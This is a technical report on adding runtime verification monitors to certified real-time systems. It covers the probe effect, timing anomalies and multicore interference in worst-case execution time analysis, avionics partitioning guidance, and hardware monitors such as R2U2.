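Tran and colleagues saw a similar result in a simulation of cache delays, but it came from a fault in the model. Cutting one task's execution time from 8 to 7 made another task miss its deadline because the model sometimes added a delay for reloading blocks that a task had not yet loaded. A better model removed the problem, and they proved that shorter execution times could not cause a missed deadline in their simplified system, which had one processor and a simple instruction cache.

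But even with the better model, lengthening one task's period from 12 to 13 made another task late. So an operator who runs a monitor less often to reduce its interference should still repeat the analysis. Djika and colleagues report a monitoring tool that looks for the conditions behind scheduling anomalies while a system is in service, and it has run on a processor built for use in space.

### The probe effect

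Watson (2022), in *Kernels and Tracing*, defines the probe effect as an unintended change in a system's behaviour caused by measuring it. Sánchez and colleagues reported that removing a probe can also disturb timing, and even make tasks miss deadlines.

Díaz, Abella and colleagues (2016), in *Mitigating Software-Instrumentation Cache Effects in Measurement-Based Timing Analysis*, show how a single instruction can do this. They simulated a small processor whose instruction cache held four lines of code. Reading an instruction took 4 cycles if it was in the cache and 94 if it was not. Their program contained a loop spanning five lines, so it did not fit. Inserting one measuring instruction before the loop shifted the code after it in memory, so that the loop occupied only four lines. The program then ran faster overall, even though the measuring instruction took 2 cycles.

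Anyone who tested that program with the probe and then removed the probe for service would have measured times that were too short. In the four-task example with the monitor at the highest priority, suppose that deleting a probe from the control software raised its execution time from 3 to 4.1 milliseconds. Guidance would then miss its deadline, as it did when the monitor disturbed the cache.

Leaving the probes in would avoid this, but certification practice may not accept the extra code. Díaz and colleagues suggest putting instructions that do nothing wherever a probe will go. For testing, developers replace these with real probes of the same size, so the rest of the code stays at the same addresses. In their experiments, the method raised the calculated bounds on execution time by an average of 9.3 per cent for standard test programs and 8.7 per cent for a railway application.

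Unless this method is built into the host from the start, developers have to change the approved code to add it. A sampling monitor needs no probes, but compiling it into the host's program can still shift the host's code in memory, as adding a probe does.

### Conditionally compositional, rarely composable

Hahn gives a formal definition of compositional timing. Engineers divide a system's timing into parts, calculate each part from only some of the information about the system, and combine the results. The division is compositional if, for every possible state of the system,

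actual time ≤ combined time of the parts

The response-time equation has this form, since it multiplies and adds execution times and reload delays. The inequality holds only if each figure is still a valid bound when everything runs together. If control's 3 milliseconds came from tests without the monitor, and the monitor lengthens control's runs, the equation will give a wrong answer even though the arithmetic is correct. Engineers can correct for this by adding a separate bound on the disturbance, such as the γ term. On processors with more complex pipelines, even that bound may be hard to find.

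Composable timing is a much stronger property because it requires the host's timing to stay the same when a monitor is added. In the four-task example, only a monitor at the lowest priority leaves the three host tasks' response times unchanged. Even then, the monitor must not take any lock that the host needs, and the host's execution times must already allow for any starting state of the cache. The drawback is a detection latency of 70 milliseconds.

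Hahn notes that engineers can allow for interference in advance, which gives some of the benefit of composable timing without that delay. If the original analysis had reserved 1 millisecond in every 10 for a future monitor, plus 0.5 for reloading the cache, guidance's approved response time would have been 38 milliseconds from the start. Adding a monitor within those limits would then leave the approved figure unchanged, although guidance would still run later than before. Owners of older systems usually cannot count on the original analysis having reserved this time. Puschner, Kirner and Pettit, in *Towards composable timing for real-time programs*, also find that the hardware and software structures of real-time systems fall short of both properties.

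Even with a separate monitor, engineers have to repeat the response-time calculation, which takes minutes for a few tasks on a simple processor. Checking whether the old execution times are still valid bounds could take far longer, especially if they were measured with nothing else running on the computer. Timing on one processor is compositional if the inputs to the response-time analysis are independent, but it is rarely composable.

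## Whether timing can be analysed separately on pipelined and multicore hardware

Many processors now contain several cores, so an operator could run the monitor on a core that the host does not use. The monitor would then take no processor time from the host, but it could still slow the host down, because cores usually share memory, the bus that connects them to it, and often a cache. Engineers can add a term for this to the response-time equation, as they do for cache reloading on one processor. The sum is safe only if it accounts for the full effect of each delay, and on many processors a short delay can increase the response time by more than its own length.

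### What a safe sum requires

Hahn, Jacobs and Reineke (2016), in *Enabling Compositionality for Multicore Timing Analysis*, give a more exact form of the inequality in the previous section. An execution trace τ lists the state of the whole system at every processor cycle, so its length |τ| is the execution time in cycles. A contribution function tc picks out one thing that affects timing, such as the number of cache misses in the trace. A combining operator ⊕ turns all the contributions into a single number of cycles. The functions and the operator form a timing decomposition if, for every finite trace τ,

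|τ| ≤ ⊕(tc₁(τ), tc₂(τ), …, tcₙ(τ))

The operator ⊕ must also be monotonic, meaning that raising one contribution never lowers the result. One team can then find the most cache misses any run could have while another independently finds the most bus accesses. Combining the two maxima with ⊕ gives a sound bound even if no single run reaches both.

The usual operator is addition:

i + (miss penalty × m) + (bus penalty × b) + (refresh penalty × r)

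Here i is the execution time without interference, m is the number of extra cache misses after preemption, b is the number of competing bus accesses, and r is the number of refreshes, the short pauses in which memory chips renew their contents. Each penalty is normally the direct effect of one event, such as the time another core's access occupies the bus. If a program takes 10,000 cycles by itself and has 40 extra misses and 300 competing accesses at 10 cycles each, plus 5 refreshes at 50 cycles each, the sum is 10,000 + 400 + 3,000 + 250 = 13,650 cycles.

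According to Hahn and colleagues, almost all multicore timing analyses assume that a sum like this is safe. Engineers could instead assume that every access suffers the longest possible delay, which is known as the Murphy approach. If that delay has a limit, the resulting bound would still hold whatever monitor was added, but it can be far too high. Engineers could also analyse all the cores together, cycle by cycle, but this is impractical for realistic systems. One such analysis took on average 130 times as long as a simpler method.

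### A store, a load and a multiplication

Most processors use a pipeline, which works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. Hahn and colleagues modelled a simple pipeline comparable to that of the ARM Cortex-M4, a small embedded processor, and found a case in which separately analysed timings cannot simply be added.

The program stores a value in memory, loads another value, and then multiplies two numbers that do not depend on the load. A store buffer lets the processor continue while the store waits for memory. The memory handles one request at a time, and when both kinds are waiting, it serves data requests before instruction requests.

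The original example has no cycle counts, so the ones here are illustrative. Each memory access takes 5 cycles and the multiplication takes 4. The processor is ready to fetch the multiply instruction at cycle 4 and to perform the load at cycle 8.

| Cycles | Store goes first | Another core's access goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Store | Other core's access |
| 6–10 | Fetch of the multiply instruction | Store |
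| 11–15 | Load, while the multiplication runs (11–14) | Load |
| 16–20 | Finished | Fetch of the multiply instruction |
| 21–24 | | Multiplication |

Without the other core, the memory becomes free at cycle 6. Only the fetch is ready, so it goes first, and the multiplication later overlaps with the load. With the other core, the memory becomes free at cycle 11. By then the load is also ready and takes priority, so the multiplication waits and overlaps with nothing. The program finishes at cycle 24 instead of 15, so a 5-cycle delay adds 9 cycles to the run. The extra 4 cycles are the length of the multiplication.

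### Two kinds of timing anomaly

Lundqvist and Stenström (1999), in *Timing anomalies in dynamically scheduled microprocessors*, introduced the idea of timing anomalies. They showed that on processors that can execute instructions out of order, a cache miss sometimes gives a shorter execution time than a hit. Rouizi, Asavoae and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Timing Anomalies in Predictable In-Order Pipelines*, call this a counter-intuitive anomaly. The store example is an amplification anomaly, in which a local delay causes a larger overall delay.

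Rouizi and colleagues illustrate the counter-intuitive kind with four instructions, A to D. B depends on A's result, D depends on C's, and B and C share an arithmetic unit. The table shows the cycles in which each instruction executes.

| Instruction | A takes 1 cycle | A takes 3 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3–5 |
| B | 4–6 | 8–10 |
| C | 7–9 | 5–7 |
| D | 10–13 | 8–11 |
| Last instruction completes | 14 | 13 |

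When A is fast, B reaches the shared unit first and delays C, which delays D. When A is slow, C reaches it first and D can start earlier, so the program finishes one cycle sooner.

With counter-intuitive anomalies, a cache hit can lead to a longer execution time than a miss, so an analysis that cannot tell which will happen has to follow both possibilities instead of assuming a miss. The computation this requires grows quickly. Amplification anomalies make the sum too low. Lundqvist and Stenström also described domino effects, in which the consequences of one event have no fixed limit, so no penalty is high enough to cover them.

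Anomalies do not require an advanced processor. Gebhard (2010), in *Timing Anomalies Reloaded*, found one in the LEON2, which has a rather simple structure.

### How execution time responds to interference

To find out how much these effects matter, Hahn and colleagues calculated interference response curves, which show how a program's WCET grows as other cores block more of its bus accesses. They analysed a hardware model rather than measuring a real board. The model had two cores that took turns on the bus. Each core executed instructions out of order and had small private caches and a one-entry store buffer. A memory access took 5 cycles. They plotted curves for four programs: two standard test programs, a stopwatch and a lift controller.

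The curves were not all straight lines, as they would be if the usual sum were exact. For some programs, a little interference added more time than the direct penalty. With a lot of interference, much of the delay added nothing to the running time of some programs, because the core did other work while it waited. The sum can therefore be too low for one amount of interference and much too high for another, even in the same program.

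They also calculated the smallest safe penalty per blocked access for 38 programs on several types of core. On the simplest core, which had no store buffer, the direct penalty of 5 cycles was enough for every program. Adding a one-entry store buffer to that core made 5 cycles too low for 33 of the 38 programs. On the out-of-order core in the plotted example, 36 programs needed more than 5 cycles, and one needed 15.

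The resulting errors can be small. On a four-core version with maximum interference, the usual sum fell about 1 per cent below the more detailed bound for two of the programs shown. A 10 per cent engineering margin would cover an error of that size, but a proof submitted to a regulator would still contain a false premise if it relied on the sum.

### Three ways to repair the sum

Hahn and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to build a core that freezes completely whenever another core blocks its bus access. Its internal state stays the same during the wait, so the order of instructions cannot change and the direct penalty is a safe bound on the delay. But the core can no longer do useful work while it waits, and approved systems would need a different processor.

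Another remedy is to raise the penalty. In the store example, a penalty of 9 cycles would be safe. But if another core blocks 100 accesses and only one of them triggers the anomaly, the real delay is 504 cycles, while the raised penalty gives 900. Nobody knows how to calculate a penalty that is safe for every program on a realistic processor, and no such penalty exists if the processor has domino effects.

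The third remedy keeps the direct penalty and adds the indirect effects to the program's base time. An analysis finds the largest possible value of

execution time − (bus penalty × number of blocked accesses)

over all paths through the program and all amounts of interference. In the store example, the unblocked run gives 15 − 0 = 15 and the blocked run gives 24 − 5 = 19, so the base time becomes 19. Adding 5 for the blocked access gives the correct 24. The estimate for the unblocked run is now 4 cycles too high, but a program with 100 blocked accesses and one anomaly still pays for those 4 cycles only once.

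These are the costs on the four-core model with out-of-order execution:

| Remedy | Average bound at maximum interference, relative to a detailed analysis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the core | 2.6% higher | New hardware, slower in normal use |
| Raise the penalty to 15 cycles | 2.4 times as high | Very pessimistic bounds |
| Raise the base time | 2.8% higher, and up to 13% for some programs | Analysis takes 8.6 times as long and 4.8 times as much memory |

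The third looks best for hardware already in service. Its analysis takes longer but is still practical, since all the programs together took under seven and a half hours on a desktop processor. However, it needs a detailed model of the core, and the models in these experiments did not exactly match any commercial processor.

### A predictable core with some anomalies left

Sebastian Hahn and Jan Reineke later designed a processor core, SIC, whose timing is easier to analyse. It has no branch prediction (guessing which instructions will come next), and it accesses memory in program order. In the store example, SIC would always perform the load before fetching the multiply instruction. With the same illustrative figures, the program would finish at cycle 21 without interference and at cycle 24 with it. The 5-cycle delay now adds only 3 cycles, but the program takes 6 cycles longer than before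 without interference.

Rouizi and colleagues tested SIC and an ordinary version of the same pipeline against formal definitions of both kinds of anomaly. They used a program to check every combination of cache hits and misses they had specified, for sequences of up to four instructions on the ordinary core and up to five on SIC. The five-instruction tests compared more than 21 million pairs of runs and took eight days. The researchers found amplification anomalies on both cores but no counter-intuitive anomalies on either.

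They then proved that SIC has no counter-intuitive anomalies and that a cache miss on SIC cannot amplify delays after the miss itself. A miss can still amplify delays beforehand, because an instruction fetch that needs the memory must first wait for earlier instructions to finish their data accesses. In one example, a miss takes 2 cycles longer than a hit (3 instead of 1), but the instruction finishes 4 cycles later. A fetch that hits in the cache can start immediately, using time that the pipeline would have spent waiting anyway.

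SIC's designers had already shown how to bound this effect, so a sound sum is still possible. However, their bound allows 15 cycles for the 4-cycle delay in the example. The newer proofs consider a single change between hit and miss in each pair of runs. A busy neighbouring core could cause thousands of changes in one run, and how their effects combine is still an open problem.

### A monitor on a spare core

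The flight computer in the previous section ran control, navigation and guidance on one processor, and guidance responded within 29 milliseconds. Suppose this processor is one core of several, and the operator puts the monitor on an idle core. If the original engineers measured execution times while that core was idle, their figures cover only i, the time without interference. Those figures are still correct, but they are not enough to bound the response times once the monitor is running.

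Suppose the monitor runs every 10 milliseconds and makes 2,000 memory accesses each time, and each access can hold up the host for 0.1 microseconds. One monitor run then costs the host up to 0.2 milliseconds. The cores may not start in step, so up to four monitor runs can overlap with guidance's 29 milliseconds:

29 + 4 × 0.2 = 29.8

If anomalies triple the cost of each access, as in the worst of the 38 programs on the out-of-order core, the same calculation gives 29 + 4 × 0.6 = 31.4. But control becomes ready again at 30 milliseconds, and a fifth monitor run can now overlap with guidance:

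10 + 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 + 5 × 0.6 = 35

Guidance still meets its 40-millisecond deadline, but its response time has risen by 6 milliseconds instead of 0.8. The longer guidance takes, the more monitor runs can interfere with it, which delays it further. *Introduction to partial time composability for COTS multicores* describes a circular dependence of this kind between a task's time bound and the way it is scheduled. Repeated substitution can resolve the dependence here only because the time each access takes is known.

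Finding that added time starts with a list of what the cores share. Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues (2026), in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms*, made such a list for the Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap four-core computer. They found that cores can interfere with each other through the shared cache, the bus and the memory, as expected, but also through each core's private cache. Everything in a private cache on this processor must also be in the shared cache, so if one core pushes data out of the shared cache, another core may lose its private copy. The hardware that keeps copies consistent can also invalidate data in a private cache. This matters for monitors that sample shared memory, because they use the same variables as the host.

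A small monitor with fixed buffers may fit in its own core's cache and rarely need main memory. Engineers can check this by using the processor's event counters to count the monitor's memory accesses, including during an alarm. They also have to time the host's tasks while the monitor runs, and the monitor's tasks while the host runs, because the host can also slow the monitor and increase detection latency.

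### Measured slowdowns

Recent measurements range from no slowdown to a very large one. In *Timing Interference in Multi-Core RISC-V Systems*, Wrisley, Guanciale and colleagues ran two programs on one core of a two-core processor while the other core constantly read from memory. A navigation program that made few memory requests took 7,410 milliseconds with or without the interference. A matrix multiplication, which made over ten times as many requests, slowed from 471 to 482 milliseconds.

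Pradhan, Ottaviano and colleagues (2025), in *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time*, ran image-processing programs while a memory-intensive program ran on a neighbouring core. On the Rockchip RK3568 processor, a program that tracks objects in video took up to 1.59 times as long when both programs could use the whole shared cache. When they reserved three quarters of that cache for the interfering program, the tracking program took up to 2.8 times as long. On the RK3588, which has more cache, it took at most 1.10 times as long in either case. Programs that fitted in their own core's cache barely slowed down.

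In *Per-Bank Memory Bandwidth Regulation for Predictable and Performant Real-Time Systems*, Sullivan, Mamandipoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the worst-case slowdown when cores share memory. Memory chips consist of banks that can work in parallel, but requests to the same bank have to take turns. On a Raspberry Pi 5, two accesses to different rows of one bank must be at least 60 nanoseconds apart. Each access transfers 64 bytes, so the guaranteed rate from a single bank is only about 1.07 gigabytes per second, a sixteenth of the memory's peak rate. When three cores wrote to one bank, a program that read through a large array on the fourth core took 88 times as long.

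The last column below shows what would happen to guidance if all three of the flight computer's tasks slowed down by the same factor.

| Measurement | Neighbouring cores | Execution time, relative to running alone | Guidance would respond within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation program, Wrisley and colleagues | One, reading | 1.00 | 29 ms |
| Matrix multiplication, Wrisley and colleagues | One, reading | 1.02 | 29.7 ms |
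| Object tracking on the RK3588, Pradhan and colleagues | One, loading data in advance | 1.10 | 35.2 ms |
| Object tracking on the RK3568, Pradhan and colleagues | One, writing, with the whole cache shared | 1.59 | Misses its 40 ms deadline |
| Array reading on the Raspberry Pi 5, Sullivan and colleagues | Three, writing to one bank | 88 | Misses its 40 ms deadline |

Guidance can tolerate a slowdown of up to 25 per cent. The interfering programs in these tests were designed to cause interference, and a monitor that samples a few variables should cause much less. The 88-fold slowdown also required three cores running interfering programs and an affected program that depended almost entirely on memory. That figure would be a poor prediction of a monitor's effect, but it shows that a regulator can learn little from an unqualified claim that a core is "spare".

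Engineers who run a stress test with the largest and busiest interfering program available could miss the worst-case slowdown. In Sullivan and colleagues' experiments, the interfering programs that used the most memory bandwidth caused the least slowdown. Pradhan and colleagues often saw the slowdown peak when the interfering program was about as large as the shared cache, then fall as the program grew.

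The Raspberry Pi 5's default rule for assigning memory addresses to banks is no longer the one Sullivan and colleagues used. A similar update to an approved computer could also invalidate its timing measurements, even if the monitor and the host stayed the same.

### Static, measured and probabilistic bounds

Static analysis calculates a WCET bound from the program's code and a model of the processor. It covers every input and every hardware state in the model, including combinations that testers would never think of, so it would find the store example whether or not the anomaly occurred in testing. For a regulator who wants a proof, this is the strongest kind of evidence. The method suits simple cores with good documentation.

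But the model has to be correct, and manufacturers do not always publish enough detail to build one. Sullivan and colleagues had to work out the memory layout of their test computers from access times, and Khelassi and colleagues lacked documentation for some devices on the Raspberry Pi 4. The bounds can also depend on the particular monitor. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) reports separate cache interference and WCET figures for each interfering task, so a new version of the monitor might require a new analysis of the host.

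Measurement does not need a complete model of the processor, because the tests run on the real hardware, including its undocumented behaviour. Engineers record the longest execution time they observe and add a margin. MASTECS's *A Commercial Solution for Safety Critical Multicore Timing Analysis* (2021) argues that software tools can fully automate timing analysis on a single core, but that multicore analysis needs engineers who know the system in detail to decide which shared resources to stress. MASTECS was promoting a commercial service, but the misleading stress tests support its point. A 20 per cent margin would cover the tracking program's slowdown on the RK3588 but not on the RK3568. Adding a margin gives a proven bound only if someone can show that the tests came close enough to the worst case.

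Probabilistic analysis also starts from measurements, but uses statistics to estimate how likely longer times are. In *Achieving Timing Composability with Measurement-Based Probabilistic Timing Analysis*, Kosmidis, Quiñones and colleagues argue that regulators already accept probabilities for hardware failures and could accept them for timing too, and that accurate models of complex processors are prohibitively hard to build, if they are possible at all. Their method gives a time that a program should exceed only with a tiny probability, such as 10⁻¹⁵ per hour.

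That requires a lot of extrapolation. Guidance runs 90,000 times an hour, so if a late run would be catastrophic, the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour means each run can have at most about a 10⁻¹⁴ probability of being late. A thousand test runs can directly measure probabilities only down to about 1 in 1,000. Estimates across the remaining eleven powers of ten have to come from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes.

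The statistics also require execution times that are independent of one another and come from the same distribution. Kosmidis and colleagues achieve this with caches that choose at random where to put data. This is useful for monitors because engineers can measure the host after running a deliberately disruptive program, and the resulting bound also covers any program that disturbs the cache less. They compare how much programs disturb the cache by counting the memory accesses between two uses of the same address. In simulations, the method gave bounds up to 25 per cent lower than those obtained by emptying the cache before each run.

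A manufacturer could use this to leave room for future monitors. However, the simulations covered only programs that take turns on one processor without interrupting each other, not a monitor on a spare core. Operators also cannot add random caches to a processor already in service. Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues (2025) say in *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* that the best method depends on the processor. For an old single-core computer with simple hardware, static analysis may well be best. For a modern multicore chip with incomplete documentation, the operator will probably have to rely on measurement and find a way to limit how much the monitor can interfere.

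## Whether partitions or separate hardware restore independence

An operator who cannot calculate how much a monitor will delay its host can try to separate the two. The monitor can run in a partition on the host's processor, on a dedicated core, or on a separate computer that reads the data bus. It can also be a circuit that observes the processor through a trace port (an output built for debugging), or a circuit in programmable logic (a chip whose circuits engineers can configure). More separation usually means less interference, but the monitor can also observe less of the host.

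| Where the monitor runs | What it still shares with the host | What it can observe | What the applicant still has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition on the host's processor | Processor, cache, memory, operating system | Any data the operating system lets it read | The host's remaining time is enough, including cache effects |
| Reserved core | Memory, usually the bus to it, often a cache | Shared memory | Every route for interference is known and under control |
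| Separate computer on the data bus | The bus, perhaps a power supply | Messages on the bus | It cannot disturb the bus, even when it fails |
| Hardware on a trace port | The processor's debugging circuits | Which instructions ran and when, sometimes data | Tracing cannot pause the processor |
| Programmable logic | Its source of data, sometimes the chip itself | Signals connected to it | Supplying the data costs the host nothing that matters |

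### Fixed windows on one processor

ARINC 653 is the avionics standard for operating systems that divide a processor into partitions. Engineers write a table that gives each partition fixed windows of processor time in a repeating cycle. When a window ends, the operating system switches to the next partition, even if the running program has not finished. Memory protection stops a partition from writing to another's memory, and partitions exchange data only through ports engineers set up in advance. Copilot monitors can run in partitions like these.

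The flight computer in the earlier sections runs control, navigation and guidance, and guidance responds within 29 milliseconds. If the computer's tasks always start at fixed points in a 40-millisecond cycle, the processor is idle from 33 to 40 milliseconds even when every task takes its maximum time. A monitor with a window from 33 to 34 milliseconds leaves all the response times unchanged. Its detection latency is 40 + 1 = 41 milliseconds, compared with 70 milliseconds for the lowest-priority monitor.

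The operator could speed up detection by giving the monitor the last millisecond of every 10. Detection latency would fall to 11 milliseconds, but guidance would finish at 35 milliseconds.

Time windows help most when the monitor fails. If the monitor gets stuck in a loop while running as a high-priority task, it keeps the processor indefinitely, but in a partition it loses the processor after a millisecond, when its window ends.

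The table of windows does not protect the cache. Some operating systems empty the cache at each switch so that every partition starts from the same state. In the cache that Tran and colleagues simulated, reloading all 256 blocks would take about 2 milliseconds. If the host has to do that once per cycle, guidance does not finish before control runs again at 30 milliseconds. It then has to wait for the monitor's window too, and finishes at about 35 milliseconds. So even a monitor that runs only in idle time can delay guidance by 6 milliseconds.

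Partitions are also hard to add later. If the flight computer has no partitioning operating system, the operator would have to install one under the approved software, which is a far bigger change than adding the monitor.

### What robust partitioning allows

Aviation authorities in the US and Europe have published guidance on sharing a multicore processor in the FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), and EASA's AMC 20-193, *Use of multi-core processors* (2022). The two documents have nearly identical objectives. Neither is compulsory, but an applicant who uses another method has to show that it meets the same requirements.

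The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and the hardware or any of the software is level A, B or C. An operator who activates another core has to check again whether it applies. If a steering computer has only one active core, putting a monitor on its second core could bring it under the guidance for the first time. This is true even for a level D monitor, because the steering software has a higher level.

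Applicants look for interference channels, which are properties of the platform that could let one program interfere with another. They then choose a way to control each one and verify that it works. The FAA defines robust partitioning as a combination of two things:

- **Resource partitioning:** a partition cannot corrupt another's code, data, inputs or outputs, and cannot use more than its share of any resource. A failure in hardware that serves only one partition cannot harm the others.
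- **Time partitioning:** no partition uses more than its allotted execution time on its cores, whether the other cores are all idle or all busy.

The software that enforces the partitioning needs at least the highest assurance level of any partition. A cheap level D monitor running beside level A steering software would therefore depend on a level A operating system.

Time partitioning allows the host's timing to change, provided the host stays within its allotted time. In this report's terms, timing is compositional but need not be composable. The allotment must cover the slowdown caused by activity on other cores, so it must be larger than the execution time engineers measure with those cores idle.

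The benefit for the applicant depends on what the platform provides:

| Platform | How the applicant may verify the software |
|---|---|
| Robust partitioning | Each application separately, including its WCET |
| No robust partitioning, but interference with a component is prevented or controlled | That component separately, including its WCET |
| No robust partitioning, and interference remains | With all the software running in the final configuration |

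Under the last row, an operator who adds a monitor must test the host again, even though its code hasn't changed, because engineers tested it in a final configuration that did not include the monitor. Robust partitioning avoids most of that work, but the applicant must still verify that all the software has enough time when it runs together. For level A and B systems, the applicant must also show that total demand stays within the processor's resources.

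At level C, an applicant may skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis does not require robust partitioning. The software then falls into the last row, so adding a monitor later could be expensive.

Engineers can control interference by limiting each core's memory traffic. In the previous section, a monitor on a spare core made 2,000 memory accesses every 10 milliseconds and raised guidance's response time from 29 to 29.8 milliseconds. That figure depended on the monitor working properly. If the platform stops the monitor's core after 2,000 accesses in each 10-millisecond period, the figure holds even if the monitor malfunctions. Engineers still need a sound upper bound on the delay each access causes, and the timing anomalies described earlier make that difficult.

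### Accepting an application by itself

Newer aircraft often use integrated modular avionics, in which shared computers run applications from several systems. An industry guide from 2005, DO-297, lets an authority accept the parts of such a system one at a time. It calls this incremental acceptance and divides the work into six tasks:

1. Accept a module, such as a computer with its operating system.
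2. Accept an application.
3. Accept the combined system before it goes into the aircraft.
4. Integrate and verify the system in the aircraft.
5. Change a module or an application.
6. Reuse a module or an application elsewhere.

This is the closest existing route to adding a monitor without repeating the whole certification. The developer seeks acceptance for the monitor as a new application. The computer and the other applications can keep their acceptance if those applications' windows and ports stay the same and the computer stays within the conditions of its own acceptance. The FAA's multicore guidance fits this approach because an applicant's plans for a modular platform do not have to list the applications that will run on it, so the authority can assess the platform before anyone has written the monitor.

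Even after a part is accepted, somebody still has to integrate the monitor, verify the new combination and get the installation approved before it can fly. Giving the monitor a time window also changes the configuration data, and a mistake there could take time from the steering software even if its code is unchanged. DO-297 is of little use to the owner of an older aircraft with a separate computer for each function, unless the owner is willing to replace the computer.

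### Listening to the data bus

A monitor with its own processor and memory avoids most of these problems. The multicore guidance reflects this to some extent, since its objectives do not apply between cores connected only by ordinary avionics data buses.

Operators may also have no choice but to monitor a system from outside. Rozier (2017), in *On the Evaluation and Comparison of Runtime Verification Tools*, argues that nobody can put probes into the autopilots on commercial aircraft, because of certification procedures, closed source code, export controls or secrecy, so monitors for them have to rely on outside observation. *Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* presents a framework for bought-in components that the system's builders cannot see inside.

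Aaron Kane, Philip Koopman and colleagues tried bus monitoring on data from an autonomous research vehicle. Their tool, EgMon, turned network messages into true-or-false statements and checked them against rules with time limits. It found violations of several safety requirements in logs from the vehicle's tests. In *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, Kempa, Zhang and colleagues considered its rate of false alarms too high for their own robot, though they were arguing for a different tool. The log results are good evidence that ordinary bus traffic can reveal real faults, but they cannot show whether a live monitor would disturb the bus, because the logs were checked after the vehicle had finished driving.

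A bus monitor misses anything the host does not send. If the control software calculates a command every 10 milliseconds but broadcasts only every fourth one, a violation that lasts 20 milliseconds may never appear on the bus. Messages can also arrive out of order. If an urgent command arrives before the sensor reading that justified it, the monitor may raise a false alarm.

A monitor that is meant only to listen can still do harm, so its safety needs a separate argument. On the CAN bus, which most cars use, an ordinary receiver also transmits. It confirms each message by writing one bit, and if it reads a message as malformed, it sends an error signal that destroys the message for every device. A monitor with the wrong speed setting could therefore disrupt a healthy bus. Even a correct confirmation can hide a failure, because it shows only that some device received the message. If the one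 computer that needs the message has failed, the sender still gets a confirmation from the monitor.

Many CAN controllers have a listen-only mode that turns off both kinds of transmission, but a fault or a software update could change this setting. Removing the connection to the transmitter provides stronger evidence. The applicant then has to consider electrical faults, such as a short circuit in the monitor that brings down the bus. This argument is still easier to make than one about caches and memory, because it does not depend on what the monitor's software does.

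### Following the processor from outside

A monitor on the bus can detect that the steering task started late or ran too long only if the effect shows up in a message. A trace port gives a closer view. The processor's debugging circuits send out a compressed record of the instructions it executes, and separate hardware reconstructs the program's path from that record without needing probes in the host.

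Tracing can still affect timing, because some processors can be set to wait when they produce trace data faster than the port can send it. Others discard the excess data. Discarding is safer for an approved system, but it leaves gaps in the monitor's evidence. Many finished products also leave the port disabled or unconnected.

Engineers can get a similar view by putting an observer in programmable logic next to the processor. *Enforcing Timeliness and Safety in Mission-Critical Systems* (Casimiro, Gouveia and Rufino) describes one that watches the system bus for data transfers, interrupts and instruction addresses. To time a task, engineers give the observer the addresses of the task's first and last instructions. A countdown starts when the processor reaches the first instruction and stops when it reaches the last. If the countdown reaches zero before then, the task has missed its deadline.

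The observer can also check an assumption behind the deadline. The software that Casimiro and colleagues want to watch handles incoming packets and then does periodic work. Its design assumes a maximum number of packets per cycle. A counter starts at that maximum and falls by one with each packet. If it drops below zero, the assumption is false, and the observer can report this before the deadline passes. Rushby wanted monitors to check this kind of assumption.

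These observers depend on the exact build of the host program. If developers rebuild it, the first and last instructions of the timed code may move to new addresses, and the observer will then time the wrong stretch of code or nothing at all. Every later change impact analysis therefore has to include the observer, even if it never touches the host.

### R2U2

R2U2 is the most developed example of a hardware monitor for aircraft. The project began at NASA's Ames Research Center in 2013, and its name stands for "Realizable, Responsive, Unobtrusive Unit". Rozier and Schumann (2017), in *R2U2*, explain these as the three requirements for the design:

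| Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Realizable | It can express useful rules, fit different platforms and take new rules between missions |
| Responsive | It reports within a known time, as soon as it has enough information |
| Unobtrusive | It does not change the host's behaviour, break its timing guarantees, harm its certifiability or exceed its limits on size, weight and power |

The last requirement is very close to the FaCTS constraints for Copilot. But R2U2 can meet the timing part in hardware, where the monitor runs in parallel with the host and takes no processor time from it.

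The hardware version works in three stages. It first filters sensor readings and messages and turns them into true-or-false values. Circuits called observers then check timed rules against those values. Each rule about future events has two observers. One reports true or false as soon as the answer is certain, and the other reports true, false or "maybe" at every time step, which shows the monitor is still running. Finally, a Bayesian network, a model of how likely different faults are to produce different symptoms, estimates what has gone wrong.

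Engineers grounded NASA's Swift, an uncrewed electric aircraft with a 13-foot wingspan, for 48 hours while they looked for what had corrupted the data from its magnetometer, which measures the Earth's magnetic field. The cause was a configuration mismatch. Rozier and Schumann report that R2U2 diagnosed the problem in real time when given the recorded flight data. One of its rules required about 64 packets per second, and another allowed no more than one bad packet every 30 seconds. In one simulated failure, the symptoms fitted both a broken sensor and a receiving error in the flight computer. R2U2's diagnostic network could distinguish the two only by assuming in advance that sensors fail more often.

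Designers can load new rules into R2U2 without rebuilding its circuits. That could make later approvals easier, since the hardware evidence stays valid when only the rules change. However, the link that carries data to the monitor has often limited what it can check.

R2U2 has run on or with several kinds of aircraft, including the Swift, the smaller DragonEye and an eight-rotor drone, in work ranging from case studies with recorded data to real deployments. In 2017, Rozier and Schumann still called it a research prototype and said that nobody had extensively validated it for every configuration. Aurandt, Jones and Rozier later found several errors while writing out proofs by hand for *Towards a Safe, Verified Runtime Monitor for Embedded Systems*. In one published algorithm, a queue with room for a single result always appeared to be empty. Isolation would have protected the host from that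 error but would not have made the monitor's reports correct.

### Adding hardware monitors to existing machines

The constraints on adding a monitor to Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, were close to those an operator faces with a system already in service. Robonaut2's safety system could not distinguish a faulty position sensor in the knee from a dangerously high force, so it froze the robot until ground controllers worked out the cause. Launching new hardware for a monitor was not a realistic option, so the monitor had to fit in the programmable chip beside the knee, which already controlled the joint.

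Even the smallest version of R2U2 did not fit, so Kempa and colleagues redesigned its queues and observers to use less space. They tested the result on Robonaut2 hardware on loan from NASA. The monitor distinguished the knee faults without false alarms and triggered a response. *Embedding runtime verification post-deployment for real-time health management of safety-critical systems* (Kempa, 2019) describes the addition as provably unobtrusive.

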